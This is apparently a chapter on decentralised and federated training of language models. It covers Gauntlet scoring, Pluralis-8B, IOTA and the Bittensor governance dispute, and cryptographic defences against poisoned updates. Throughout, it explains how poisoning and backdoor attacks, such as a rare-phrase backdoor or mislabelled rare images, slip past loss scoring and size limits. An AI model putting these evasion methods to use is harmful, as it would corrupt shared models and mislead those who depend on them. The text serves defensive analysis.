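The network used a scoring system called Gauntlet to tell useful updates from useless ones. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier run of Gauntlet on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

1. **Quick checks.** The validator checks that an update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own to estimate how many steps out of date the participant's model is.
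2. **Loss before and after.** For a sample of participants, the validator measures the model's loss on random training text, applies a small part of one update, and measures the loss again. The score is L(w) − L(w + βΔ), where w is the current model, Δ is the update and β keeps the step small.
3. **Assigned and unassigned data.** Each participant must train on text that the system assigns to it. The validator repeats the loss test on that text and records +1 if the update helps more there than on the random text, or −1 if it helps less. It keeps a running average of these results.
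4. **Persistent ranking.** The validator ranks the sampled participants by their loss scores on random text and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as a chess federation does after a tournament.
5. **Payment.** The final score is the long-term rating multiplied by the running average from step 3. The validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and divides the reward in proportion.
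6. **Selection and scaling.** The highest-scoring participants' updates go into the model with equal weight, after scaling that stops an unusually long update from dominating.

Suppose an update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.492 on random text and from 2.510 to 2.498 on the participant's assigned text. The improvement is larger on the assigned text (0.012 versus 0.008), so the participant gets +1. Someone who copies another participant's update gets about the same improvement on both texts. The copier's +1s and −1s cancel over time, so the final score is close to zero even if the copied update is excellent. The same test catches one person who submits identical work from several accounts.

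The ratings are necessary because loss scores vary greatly from round to round, even for a participant who always works the same way. In simulations, the ratings quickly distinguished a participant who trained on twice as much text from an ordinary one, and fell for a participant whose model was three steps behind. Squaring the scores reduces the incentive to split hardware between accounts. One account that scores 4 above the lowest earns 16 shares, whereas two accounts that each score 2 above it earn 8 in total.

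Scaling deals with attacks like hospital A's false update of 15. The 2025 version gives every update the same length, and Covenant-72B scales updates relative to the median length. A hostile participant can still choose the direction of its update. In the smaller run, each validator could compare only five participants per round, although 15 updates went into the model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a bad update could get in before its sender's score falls, and that the scoring may miss some attacks. For example, a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase would hardly change the loss on random text.

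### What the validator controls

Bittensor's blockchain handles only a small part of this system.

| Function | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Registration of participants | Blockchain |
| Keys for reading each participant's storage | Blockchain |
| Validators' scores and token payments | Blockchain |
| Storage of updates | Each participant's account with the cloud provider Cloudflare |
| Storage of the prepared training text | Cloud storage |
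| Training and scoring | Participants' and validators' own computers |

Cloud storage lets participants share files without connecting to one another directly, and its timestamps show who met the deadline. It also makes the network dependent on the provider, and nobody can recheck an old score unless the participant has kept the file.

Several validators influence the payments, but in the 2025 design the one with the largest stake has two further tasks. It publishes the list of updates that go into the model, and it publishes the checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from which newcomers start. It could leave out a competitor's update or give newcomers a corrupted model. Others could notice by reading the updates and repeating the scoring, but participants who ignored the list would end up with a different model and lose their rewards. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for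 simplicity and suggest that later versions could share out these tasks.

Covenant AI's researchers also managed the large training run themselves. They extended the schedule when fewer people than expected took part, made each update to the model smaller when progress stalled, and did the final training, which prepared the model for conversation, outside the network.

### Why Covenant-72B is not evidence about privacy

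The model trained on public web text, so letting everyone download the updates exposed nothing confidential. If hospitals used the same system with patient records, any participant could attempt gradient inversion or membership inference on the others' updates. Sending only the largest changes after 30 local steps might make these attacks harder, but it gives no privacy guarantee.

The scoring also depends on this openness. Comparing assigned with unassigned text is a kind of membership inference, since it works only if an update reveals which text produced it. Adding enough noise for strong differential privacy would weaken the test, and secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that the validator needs to score. The validator also needs the assigned text, which a hospital could not hand over. Covenant-72B is therefore evidence that strangers can coordinate a large training run,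 but it does not show that they can do so confidentially.

### Pluralis-8B, a model in seven pieces

Every participant in Covenant-72B had the whole model. The company Pluralis Research instead split its model across machines, so people could take part with a single consumer graphics card. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first large public run, Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributor nodes helped to train the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of public educational text.

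The model consists of seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's computer holds only one. Separate programs called trainers send a piece of text through the first stage and pass each stage's output to a computer that holds the next. They then go through the stages in reverse so that each computer can calculate its gradient. The design makes the data passed between stages about 100 times smaller. Computers that hold the same stage also average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so they average the whole stage every 400 steps.

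The run tolerated unreliable participants well. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and when many left at once, the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of computing capacity, this was 63% of the throughput of an ordinary cluster training a similar model. The final training loss was 2.41. A comparison run on a reliable cluster had a slightly lower loss, but ran for less than half as many steps.

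Pluralis had the full model during this run, because it ran all the computers for the first and last stages and at least four for each stage in between. Its computers also did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full model, but that was true only of the outside contributors. They also write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

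Participation was also restricted. A central service checked each applicant's hardware, connection and software, assigned the applicant a stage, and issued a short-lived signed credential. The company could exclude a participant by refusing to renew the credential. With places for only 60 contributors at a time, the service admitted 208 of the 612 computers that applied, counted by internet address. Those it admitted typically waited almost six hours.

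The main benefit of dividing the model is economic. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, whereas a contributor who holds one stage of Pluralis-8B cannot run or sell the model alone. The researchers hope that dividing the model could let a network keep its value for the people who trained it. The division does not protect the training text, because the trainers read it.

### Paying for work in IOTA

Gauntlet pays for results, so participants can earn more by using extra data or tuning their settings. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* by Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) presents a design for another Bittensor subnet, which pays contributors for the amount of work they do. IOTA too divides a model between contributors, directed by a central orchestrator. In the competition it replaces, each contributor trained a whole model and the winner took the entire reward, which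 encouraged contributors to keep good models to themselves.

An IOTA contributor earns a fixed score for each backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient. A validator picks a contributor at random, without telling it, and repeats the contributor's work. If the results are similar enough, the contributor gets its score, which expires after a fixed time. With a score that lasts ten hours and a check every half hour, a contributor's income would depend on its last 20 scores. Scores that last longer make income steadier but let a bad contributor keep earning for longer.

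Repeating the work is a more direct check than measuring the loss, but it requires everyone to follow the same procedure. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves contributors no room to improve the algorithm. The validator also needs the contributor's inputs, so this check would not suit private data either.

IOTA also uses duplication to check the averaging. It divides the parameters into as many sections as there are pairs of contributors, and both members of a pair average the same section. Fifty contributors make 1,225 pairs. If five fail, the only sections lost are the ten whose two contributors both failed, or 0.8% of the total. If a contributor cheats, its averages will differ from those of every honest partner. Quinque and colleagues argue that contributors cannot collude because they know only their own assignments, but two contributors could compare their lists, find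 the section they share and agree on a false average for it.

The paper also proposes CLASP, which records the route of each piece of text through the network and looks for contributors whose routes have unusually high losses. The evidence for it is a simulation with 25 contributors, and the researchers left CLASP out of the first release.

### Rewarding agreement

Peer prediction pays participants according to how their answers relate to each other, so it needs no reference answer and nobody has to repeat the work. Witt and colleagues propose using it for federated learning, with each client labelling images from a public test set.

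The method compares two clients' answers in two ways, because if it paid them whenever they agreed, both could label every image "healthy" without training a model. On a bonus task, both clients label the same image. For the penalty, the method compares one client's answer for one image with the other's answer for a different image. In a simple version, the payment goes up by 1 if the bonus answers match and down by 1 if the penalty answers match.

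Suppose half of the images show a disease, and a trained model is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest clients agree on the same image with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

| What both clients do | Agreement on the same image | Agreement on different images | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and answer honestly | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Always answer "healthy" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
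| Answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Answer "healthy" if the image is bright | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The first three rows show why the method works. The last row, which assumes that half of the images are bright, shows a weakness. The mechanism rewards any information the clients share about an image, and brightness is easier to measure than disease. Clients who secretly agree to base their reports on a feature like brightness earn more than honest ones. Random pairing helps only if most potential partners are honest.

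Witt and colleagues also point out that the scoring rule they prefer, Correlated Agreement, requires knowledge of how the answers are distributed and still takes too much computation for a smart contract. This kind of peer prediction does not require readable updates, since clients reveal only their labels for public images. But a client could label the images honestly and then submit a poisoned update, so the updates would need a separate check.

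### The dispute over Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly manage the account that authorises network upgrades, and Dare said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controls this group. Dare and Steeves had both co-authored the 2025 paper on Gauntlet.

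Dare accused Steeves of stopping token payments to Covenant's subnets, ending its power to moderate its own channels, withdrawing its subnet infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company. TAO fell 15% within two hours, from $338 to $285.

Steeves denied the accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, referring to the payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he did not understand the accusation about infrastructure. He did not respond to the claim that he controls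 the upgrades.

The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. Under Bittensor's current rules, buying and selling a subnet's tokens changes how many new tokens the subnet receives. Steeves said that his sales had this effect and that any other holder's sales would too. A large investor can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. The published statements do not show how much Steeves's sales reduced the subnet's income in this case.

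Lui and Sun had already found that a few accounts dominated Bittensor. They examined all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts together held a majority. Contributors' rewards also correlated more strongly with their stake than with their performance scores. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. Their data ends just before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens between subnets, so the figures may not describe the network in 2026. Lui and Sun recommend capping how much of an account's stake counts, but a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting their stake between several accounts.

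Covenant AI could leave because it had published its model under an open licence and controlled its own training software, but it could not take the payment system with it. A hospital consortium would face the same problem if one member could rewrite the contract that admits clients and counts their updates. If ten hospitals need seven signatures to add a block, they should require at least seven to change the contract.

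## Checking contributions that nobody may read

Most defences against poisoning compare the clients' updates with one another. Gauntlet measures how each update changes the loss, the median ignores extreme values, and FoolsGold detects updates that are too similar. Encryption and masking hide the individual updates that these methods need.

Suppose ten hospitals encrypt their updates and weight them equally. For one parameter, nine of them send values between −0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5, and the tenth sends 19.5. The decrypted average is 2.0 instead of about 0.05. The hospitals can see that something went wrong but not who caused it, so if they repeat the round, the attacker can do it again. A more careful attacker would send 1.5, which shifts the average by only 0.15 and might pass unnoticed.

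Privacy noise makes poisoned updates harder to detect. In the earlier example of shared noise, each of 100 clients clips its update to a length of 2.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter. With a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 1,000, which is 400 times the maximum length of an honest update before noise is added. Any limit on the length of noisy updates must allow for this noise, so an attacker could leave out the noise and send a much larger poisoned update instead.

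Each client can attach a proof that its hidden update obeys an agreed rule. Producing the proof can take seconds or weeks, depending on the rule.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The proofs start from commitments like the Pedersen ones described earlier, which also let anyone add up the hidden values. In a small example, the commitment to m is 2^m · 3^r modulo 23, where r is random. Hospital A commits to 2 with r = 1 and publishes 12. Hospital B commits to 3 with r = 2 and publishes 3. Multiplying the two published numbers gives 36, or 13 modulo 23, which is the commitment to 2 + 3 = 5 with r = 1 + 2 = 3.

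A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden values is true and reveals nothing else. In a classic example, a hospital has published 13, which is 2⁷ modulo 23, and wants to prove that it knows the exponent, 7.

1. The hospital picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The hospital sends 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, reduced to 4 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
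4. The verifier checks that 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³ modulo 23. Both are 16.

Someone who does not know the exponent can prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. With challenges of about 250 bits, guessing the right one is practically impossible. The verifier learns nothing about the 7, because anyone could produce an equally convincing record by choosing the challenge and answer first and calculating a first message that fits them. In practice, the hospital derives the challenge from a hash of its first message. The proof then needs no reply from the verifier, and an auditor can check it years later.

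Range proofs extend this idea to show that a hidden number lies within set limits. For a range of 0 to 7, a client commits to the number's three binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. The verifier combines these commitments with weights of 1, 2 and 4 and checks that the result matches the commitment to the number. Bulletproofs, a proof system from 2018, can compress the range proofs for 262,144 eight-bit numbers into about 1.5 KB.

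### Limiting the size of an update

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added range proofs to secure aggregation with masks. Each client turns every parameter w into a pair, (g^w · h^r, g^r), where g and h are public and r is the mask. The server multiplies the clients' pairs and removes the total mask, which leaves g raised to the sum of the parameters. Finding an unknown exponent is normally infeasible, but the server can find a sum of 32 bits or fewer. The second half of each pair lets the server check the total mask, so a client cannot secretly spoil the sum with a false mask.

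To limit an update's length to B, the client proves that the squares of its parameters add up to less than B². It also proves that each parameter is within a fixed range, because the arithmetic wraps round and the square of an enormous number could otherwise come out small. If the ten hospitals set a limit of 0.5, the attacker can shift the average by at most 0.05.

For an update of 262,000 parameters, these proofs took 157 seconds on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. The upload grew 72-fold, to 75 MB. At the same rate, an update of 10 million parameters would take about 100 minutes to prove on the larger machine and require an upload of about 2.9 GB.

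Spot checks save time if the rule limits each parameter separately. The server chooses which parameters to check after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a random sample of about 3,700 will miss them all only once in 100 million attempts. Checking only a sample cut proving time from 154 seconds to 9. A sample would probably miss a single altered parameter, so spot checks do not work for a limit on total length, which an attacker can break with one enormous value.

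In full training runs on an image model with 273,000 parameters, rounds with spot checks took six times as long as rounds with plain secure aggregation. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, they took only 1.3 times as long, because training the model already took up most of each round.

Later systems handle cheating clients better. RoFL abandons a round if the masks do not add up, so a malicious client can keep interrupting the training. One version of ACORN (2023) removes the cheating client's contribution and continues, but it needs 9 to 13 exchanges per round with 1,000 clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs only three, however many clients there are. Each client encrypts its update under its own key, using learning with errors. The sum of the ciphertexts decrypts under the sum of the keys, so the clients need a more elaborate protocol only for the keys,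 which are much shorter than the updates. *Armadillo* computed a sum up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN, but each client did about 1.6 times as much computation.

Armadillo protects the updates only from a server that follows the protocol, and its tested settings assume that at most 5% of the clients are malicious. In a consortium of ten hospitals, 5% is less than one hospital, so the consortium would need different settings.

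### Small attacks on rare cases

Lycklama and colleagues also tested which attacks a limit on the length of updates stops. Without a limit, a single client could make a digit-recognition model classify 7 as 1 in a single round by multiplying its update by 30. A limit prevented this. They recommend setting it at about 1.5 times the median length that clients report, because honest updates shrink during training and a few false reports hardly change the median.

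The limit was much less effective when the attacker chose a rare target, the European 7 with a bar through it. An attacker who took part in every round got the model to misread half of these after 75 rounds. A similar attack made an image model classify half of the pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after 500 rounds. Attacks on common images succeeded less than 10% of the time, because many honest clients have such images and keep correcting the model. Most have ordinary 7s, for example, but few have barred ones.

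The attacker can do this without tampering with the update, by mislabelling its own barred 7s and training normally. The resulting update is of ordinary size. Lycklama and colleagues consider this a minor concern for phones, since a server that picks from hundreds of thousands of phones will rarely choose the same one repeatedly. But ten hospitals would normally all take part in every round, which gives a dishonest hospital the repeated access this attack needs.

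### Taking the median of encrypted values

A robust rule such as the median could stop some attacks that a size limit allows, but it requires comparisons, which are slow under encryption. A normal sorting program uses each result to choose the next comparison, but an aggregator that cannot see the results has to carry out every comparison that might be needed.

Comparing every pair of values from ten hospitals takes 45 comparisons per parameter, or 450 million for an update of 10 million parameters. If each comparison took one TFHE bootstrapping of 40 milliseconds, a single round would take about seven months on one processor. Better sorting methods and parallel hardware would shorten this, but numbers with realistic precision need more than one bootstrapping per comparison.

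Krum compares the distances between whole updates and selects the update closest to its neighbours. Ten hospitals have only 45 such distances, so Krum needs far fewer comparisons, but calculating each distance requires multiplying hidden values for every parameter. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider it unclear whether the median, Krum and similar rules work with existing secure aggregation, which mostly handles sums. They therefore assume that clients follow the protocol, although they acknowledge that one malicious client can prevent a model trained by averaging from converging.

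*ByzSFL* (2025) avoids encrypted comparisons by having each client calculate the weight of its own update. The client uses a rule called FLTrust to compare its unencrypted update with a trusted reference update. The weight depends on the cosine similarity of the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a reference of (1, 0), an update of (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6. The client proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the weight correctly, so the aggregator only has to add encrypted numbers.

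Such rules can also reject honest clients. A children's hospital may send an unusual update because its patients are unusual, and no proof can show whether an outlier comes from poisoning or from rare data.

### Checking the aggregator

A plain sum is easy to check. The clients publish commitments to their updates, and everyone multiplies these to get a commitment to the total. The aggregator then reveals the total and the sum of the random numbers. In the example, it would reveal 5 and 3, and anyone could confirm that 2⁵ · 3³ leaves a remainder of 13. If a ledger fixes the list of commitments before the aggregator starts, the aggregator cannot leave out hospital C, because the sums without C's values would not match the product.

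It is harder to prove that the aggregator excluded the right updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed to make this provable. The clients scale their updates to the same length, and the aggregator adds these up and calculates how similar each one is to the total. It keeps the updates whose similarity is above a fixed threshold and averages them at their original lengths. For each client, it also commits to a 1 (accepted) or a 0 (rejected) and proves that this matches the comparison with the threshold. Nobody else learns which updates it rejected or how many, so attackers cannot use the rejections to work out what the filter will accept.

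The design avoids operations that take a lot of computation to prove. The usual way to check whether the cosine similarity of vectors a and b is at least 0.9 is to divide a · b by the product of their lengths, which involves square roots. The proof instead shows that a · b is not negative and that (a · b)² is at least 0.81 times the product of the squared lengths.

The researchers tested the filter on three datasets against six attacks, with up to 40% malicious clients. Average accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without an attack, compared with 2.8 points lower for the median and 4.1 for Krum. Their earlier filter reduced accuracy by only 1.8 points, but its calculations are impractical to prove. In separate tests of the cryptography, the proofs took minutes and were hundreds of megabytes in size, and both the time and size grow with the number of parameters times the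 number of clients.

This protocol catches an aggregator that cheats, but it doesn't protect against one that follows the rules and inspects the updates, because the aggregator receives every update in readable form. The filter compares only the directions of updates, so an enormous update that points in roughly the right direction would pass and then dominate the average. The clients would still need a limit on update size.

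### PoCoFL

In *PoCoFL*, George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) present a framework in which a consortium agrees on its rules in advance, and clients and aggregators attach a proof of compliance to each message. One of the four versions they built uses threshold ElGamal encryption to keep updates encrypted from when they leave the client until their sum is decrypted.

ElGamal pairs have the same form as those in RoFL, but several key holders each have a share of the secret key needed to decrypt them. A toy version again uses powers of 2 modulo 23. Three key holders have the shares 2, 3 and 4, which add up to a secret key of 9, so the public key is 2⁹ mod 23 = 6. To encrypt m, a client picks a random r and sends (2^r, 2^m · 6^r).

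- Hospital A encrypts 2 with r = 1 and sends (2, 1).
- Hospital B encrypts 3 with r = 2 and sends (4, 12).
- Multiplying the matching parts gives (8, 12), an encryption of the sum.
- The key holders raise 8 to the power of their shares and get 18, 6 and 2. The product of these leaves 9.
- Dividing 12 by 9 modulo 23 gives 9, because 9 × 9 leaves 12. Since 9 is 2⁵, the sum is 5.

Each client proves that its ciphertexts contain the same numbers as its commitments, that each number is within a fixed range, and that the squares of the numbers add up to less than the agreed limit. Each key holder proves that it used its real key share. For example, the first key holder published 2², or 4, when the keys were set up. It now proves that the same exponent turns 2 into 4 and 8 into 18. Without this proof, it could return a different number and alter the sum unnoticed.

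With five clients and three key holders, a client took 2.5 seconds to encrypt its update and produce the proofs. Adding the updates and decrypting the sum took 31 seconds, and an independent check of the whole round took 7 seconds. Each client's message was 623 KiB. Each encrypted number takes at least 64 bytes, so the update had at most about 10,000 parameters. If the time grew in proportion, a client would need at least 40 minutes per round for an update with 10 million parameters. The measurements come from a machine with 32 virtual processors and exclude network delays.

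The other three versions prove more demanding rules with EZKL, a general-purpose proof tool.

| What the client proves | Update encrypted? | Client's proof | Aggregator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its update is within a size limit | Yes | 2.5 seconds | 31 seconds |
| The new model has a low loss on its own data | No | 80 seconds | 121 seconds |
| The new model stays close to one that learned earlier tasks | No | 542 seconds | 569 seconds |
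| Its update follows from the agreed way of adapting the model to its patients | No | 640 seconds | 524 seconds |

Checking one of the EZKL proofs took less than four seconds, so most of the burden falls on whoever has to prove compliance. In a separate test without cryptography, 20 of 100 clients twice submitted a model that always answered "0". Rejecting updates that failed the loss rule raised the final accuracy from 33% to 49%.

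In the table, the encrypted version proves only that updates are within a size limit, which an attack on rare cases can satisfy. The versions with stricter rules publish the updates and so expose them to gradient inversion. The framework allows a consortium to combine encryption with the stricter rules, but George and colleagues did not build or measure such a version.

In the prototype, a trusted dealer generates the complete secret key and hands out the shares, so it can decrypt every update if it keeps a copy. A real consortium would want the key holders to create the key together, as the threshold schemes described earlier allow. The published times exclude key generation.

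The guarantee also begins only when an update enters the official record. An aggregator could ignore an update instead of recording it, and George and colleagues suggest a public append-only log to prevent this. A quantum computer could one day decrypt stored ElGamal ciphertexts, though not Pedersen commitments. Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that, to forge a proof, an attacker would need the quantum computer during training.

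### Proving that training took place

None of these rules shows how a client produced its update. A proof of training covers every calculation from the committed records to the finished update, so it excludes updates that a client made up.

In PoCoFL, the proof for the loss rule takes 80 seconds and covers the model's predictions for only four images. If the time grew in proportion, a client with 600 images would need more than three hours to prove its loss on all of them. Proving the training itself would take even longer, because training also involves a backward pass and usually goes through the data several times.

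Specialised proof systems are faster. The one in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a single pass over 60,000 images, which takes 3,750 steps, would take about 39 days. Trusted hardware can certify a computation much faster, but the clients then have to trust its manufacturer.

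Even a complete proof of training would not stop the attack on barred 7s, because the attacker trains correctly on false labels. The proof covers the data the client committed to, which may be invented. A consortium can require hospitals to commit to their datasets when they join, as George and colleagues suggest, which prevents them from switching to different data later. Someone would still have to inspect the records to check that they are genuine.

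### Proving that the noise is random

A client that leaves out its share of the noise gets a more accurate model, but publishing the noise for inspection would let others subtract it. A proof that the noise came from a particular formula is not enough if the client could choose the random number that goes into it.

The solution is to let the client and the verifier choose the random number together. Suppose the noise comes from a public table whose ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2.

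1. The client picks a secret number, 7, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The verifier then publishes its own random number, 4.
3. The client adds the two modulo 10, which gives 1, and takes entry 1 of the table, −1, as its noise.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it followed these steps and added the result to its update.

The client cannot choose its noise, because it committed to the 7 before it saw the 4. If it had seen the 4 first, it could have picked a number that leads to a zero. The verifier doesn't know the 7, so it cannot work out the noise. Clients must also not be able to drop out and start again, or they could repeat the procedure until the noise was small. A real system would use a much larger table or a formula, and would need a fresh random number for every parameter.

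The client commits to its exact update and its noise separately. It uses the same kind of range proof as RoFL to show that the norm of the exact update is within the clipping limit, and it also proves that the encrypted message is the sum of the exact update and the noise. This prevents an attacker from hiding poison in the margin allowed for noise.

This is enough when the guarantee covers a client's whole contribution, as it does for a phone. Hospitals that protect individual patients with DP-SGD clip the gradient of every record at every step, so they have to prove that they carried out the whole training run correctly. Two systems do this for a single trainer. George and colleagues describe *VeriDP* (2026) as a proof of each step of DP-SGD. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lets an auditor confirm the privacy guarantee without seeing the data or the model,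 but training and certifying a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, took about 100 hours.

### Recomputing only when someone objects

Optimistic schemes avoid most of this work by accepting a result unless someone challenges it before a deadline. Whoever did the computation publishes the result, leaves a deposit and records a hash of the model after every step. Anyone may repeat the computation. If a challenger gets a different result, the two sides look for the first step where they disagree.

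For a computation of 1,000 steps, the two parties in a dispute first compare their hashes at step 500. If these match, their results diverge in the second half, so they compare step 750 next. They keep halving the range, and after about ten comparisons only one step remains. A smart contract or an agreed referee repeats that step, and whoever was wrong loses a deposit. Witt and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen client could combine the updates under such a scheme.

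When everyone is honest, this takes little more work than the computation itself. But it is safe only if at least one honest party repeats the work and can afford to object. That party also needs the inputs, which rules out checking a hospital's training on patient records.

Both sides must also get the same digits from the same calculation, and ordinary training software does not ensure this. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. Different graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, so an honest trainer could lose a dispute. The parties can fix the order of every operation, which slows training, or accept small differences, which lets a cheat alter results within that margin.

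Adding ciphertexts has neither problem, because ciphertexts are whole numbers that all the hospitals may see. Ten hospitals could therefore use challenges to check the encrypted sum, and use zero-knowledge proofs only to check the size of each update, the noise and the decryption.

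## Complete systems, their costs and simpler alternatives

A consortium whose members trust neither the aggregator nor one another would want to combine noise, encryption, proofs and a ledger. Suppose 20 hospitals want to train a model with 10 million parameters in 100 rounds. Each has 10,000 patients, and no patient attends more than one hospital.

The hospitals protect individual patients rather than each hospital's whole contribution, which would take up to 10,000 times as much noise to hide. Each round is a single gradient step that includes every patient, so the guarantee does not depend on secret sampling. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of at least 10C, where C is the clipping length, even if five hospitals leave out or reveal their shares of the noise. Over 100 rounds this gives μ = 1, or ε = 4.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training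 data could then identify at most 9% of the patients in it.

### Following one update

Hospital A's update for round 12 goes through eight steps.

1. **Fetch.** A downloads the current model and compares its hash with the ledger.
2. **Clip.** A computes one gradient per patient and shortens any that is longer than C. For one of the model's parameters, the clipped gradients add up to 37.20C.
3. **Add noise.** A converts each total into steps of a millionth of C, which are fine enough to keep rounding errors small across 10 million parameters. It then adds whole-number noise with a standard deviation of 2.58 million steps. The 37,200,000 steps become 35,270,000.
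4. **Encrypt.** A encrypts the result with the collective public key, which gives 360 MB of ciphertexts.
5. **Prove.** A proves that its hidden update is no longer than 13,000C. An honest update can reach about 12,900C, with up to 10,000C from the patients and about 8,200C from the noise, which is nearly at right angles to the rest.
6. **Record.** A sends the ciphertexts and the proof to the aggregator and posts their signed hash on the ledger.
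7. **Add.** The aggregator checks all the proofs, adds the ciphertexts and posts the hash of the sum. Any hospital can repeat the addition.
8. **Decrypt.** All 20 hospitals send partial decryptions. The total for the parameter is 412.6C, or 0.0021C per patient. The aggregator adjusts the model and posts its new hash, and a smart contract deducts ρ = 0.005 from a privacy budget of 0.5.

The costs in the table are estimates, scaled up from Morona-Mínguez and colleagues' measurements of threshold BFV and Lycklama and colleagues' measurements of size proofs. The accuracy figures come from the FEMNIST handwriting experiment and from CIFAR-10.

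| Part | Threat | Who must be honest | Loss of accuracy | Traffic per hospital and round | Computation and delay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | One patient dominates an update | Each hospital, towards its own patients | 0.9 points (handwriting) | None | A separate gradient for each patient |
| Shared noise | Attacks on the released models | At least 15 hospitals | About 2 points (handwriting), nearly 20 with clipping (CIFAR-10, ε ≈ 8) | None | Seconds |
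| Threshold encryption | The aggregator reads single updates | At least two hospitals | None | 540 MB upload | About a minute, plus 43 seconds of upload at 100 megabits per second |
| Size proofs | Oversized poisoned updates | Nobody | None | 2.9 GB upload | At least 100 minutes to prove, 13 to check each proof |
| Permissioned ledger | The aggregator omits or swaps updates | At least 14 hospitals | None | A few kilobytes, or a 7.2 GB download to recheck the sum | Seconds |

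The size proofs take up nearly all the time. Even if each hospital checks only one other hospital's proof, 100 rounds would take more than eight days. This estimate is optimistic because Lycklama and colleagues used less precise numbers and a different kind of encryption. PoCoFL combined threshold encryption with size proofs, but at its measured speed, adding and decrypting the updates would take more than eight hours per round.

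The noise may be a bigger problem. In the average gradient it has a length of about 0.18C, and the true average could well be shorter, because different patients' gradients partly cancel. If the hospitals trained only an adapter with 100,000 parameters, the noise would be a tenth as long, and the ciphertexts and proofs would be a hundredth of the size. The hospitals would need a suitable public model to start from.

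### Removing one part at a time

- **Without clipping**, a patient with very unusual records could have a gradient of length 1,000C. The noise would not hide it, and the hospitals could no longer state any ε.
- **Without noise**, every hospital would receive an exact model after each round and could use membership inference on it, and 19 colluding hospitals could recover the last one's update.
- **Without encryption**, the aggregator would see hospital A's update with only A's share of the noise. The guarantee for A's patients would weaken from ε = 4.9 to about 25.
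- **Without size proofs**, one hospital could replace the model with its own, and nobody could tell which hospital had done it.
- **Without the ledger**, the aggregator could ignore hospital C's update or give different hospitals different models. The hospitals would notice only if they compared records in some other way.

Even the complete system does not stop a hospital from training on false labels.

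### DeepChain, Biscotti and Proof of Reasoning

Published systems usually combine two or three of these techniques. In *DeepChain* (2018), Weng, Weng and colleagues combined encryption with a ledger and built a prototype on Corda, a permissioned platform. Their patent application *Auditable Privacy Protection Deep Learning Platform Construction Method Based On Block Chain* (2020) describes a matching design. Participants encrypt their parameters with Paillier, put them on the ledger and pay a deposit. Miners add the ciphertexts together for a reward, and all participants must supply key shares to decrypt the result. According to *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), honest participants receive the deposits of dishonest ones.

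Participants can lose a deposit for missing a deadline or submitting an invalid ciphertext, but a poisoned update can be a valid ciphertext and so avoid this penalty. DeepChain's encryption also does not protect the model once it is decrypted.

Threshold Paillier has since become faster. The company Ika reports about 50 decryptions per second with 100 key holders. For the 20 hospitals, an update with 8-bit parameters would fill about 42,000 ciphertexts. Decrypting the sum at Ika's reported rate would take about 14 minutes, or more than two days with one parameter per ciphertext.

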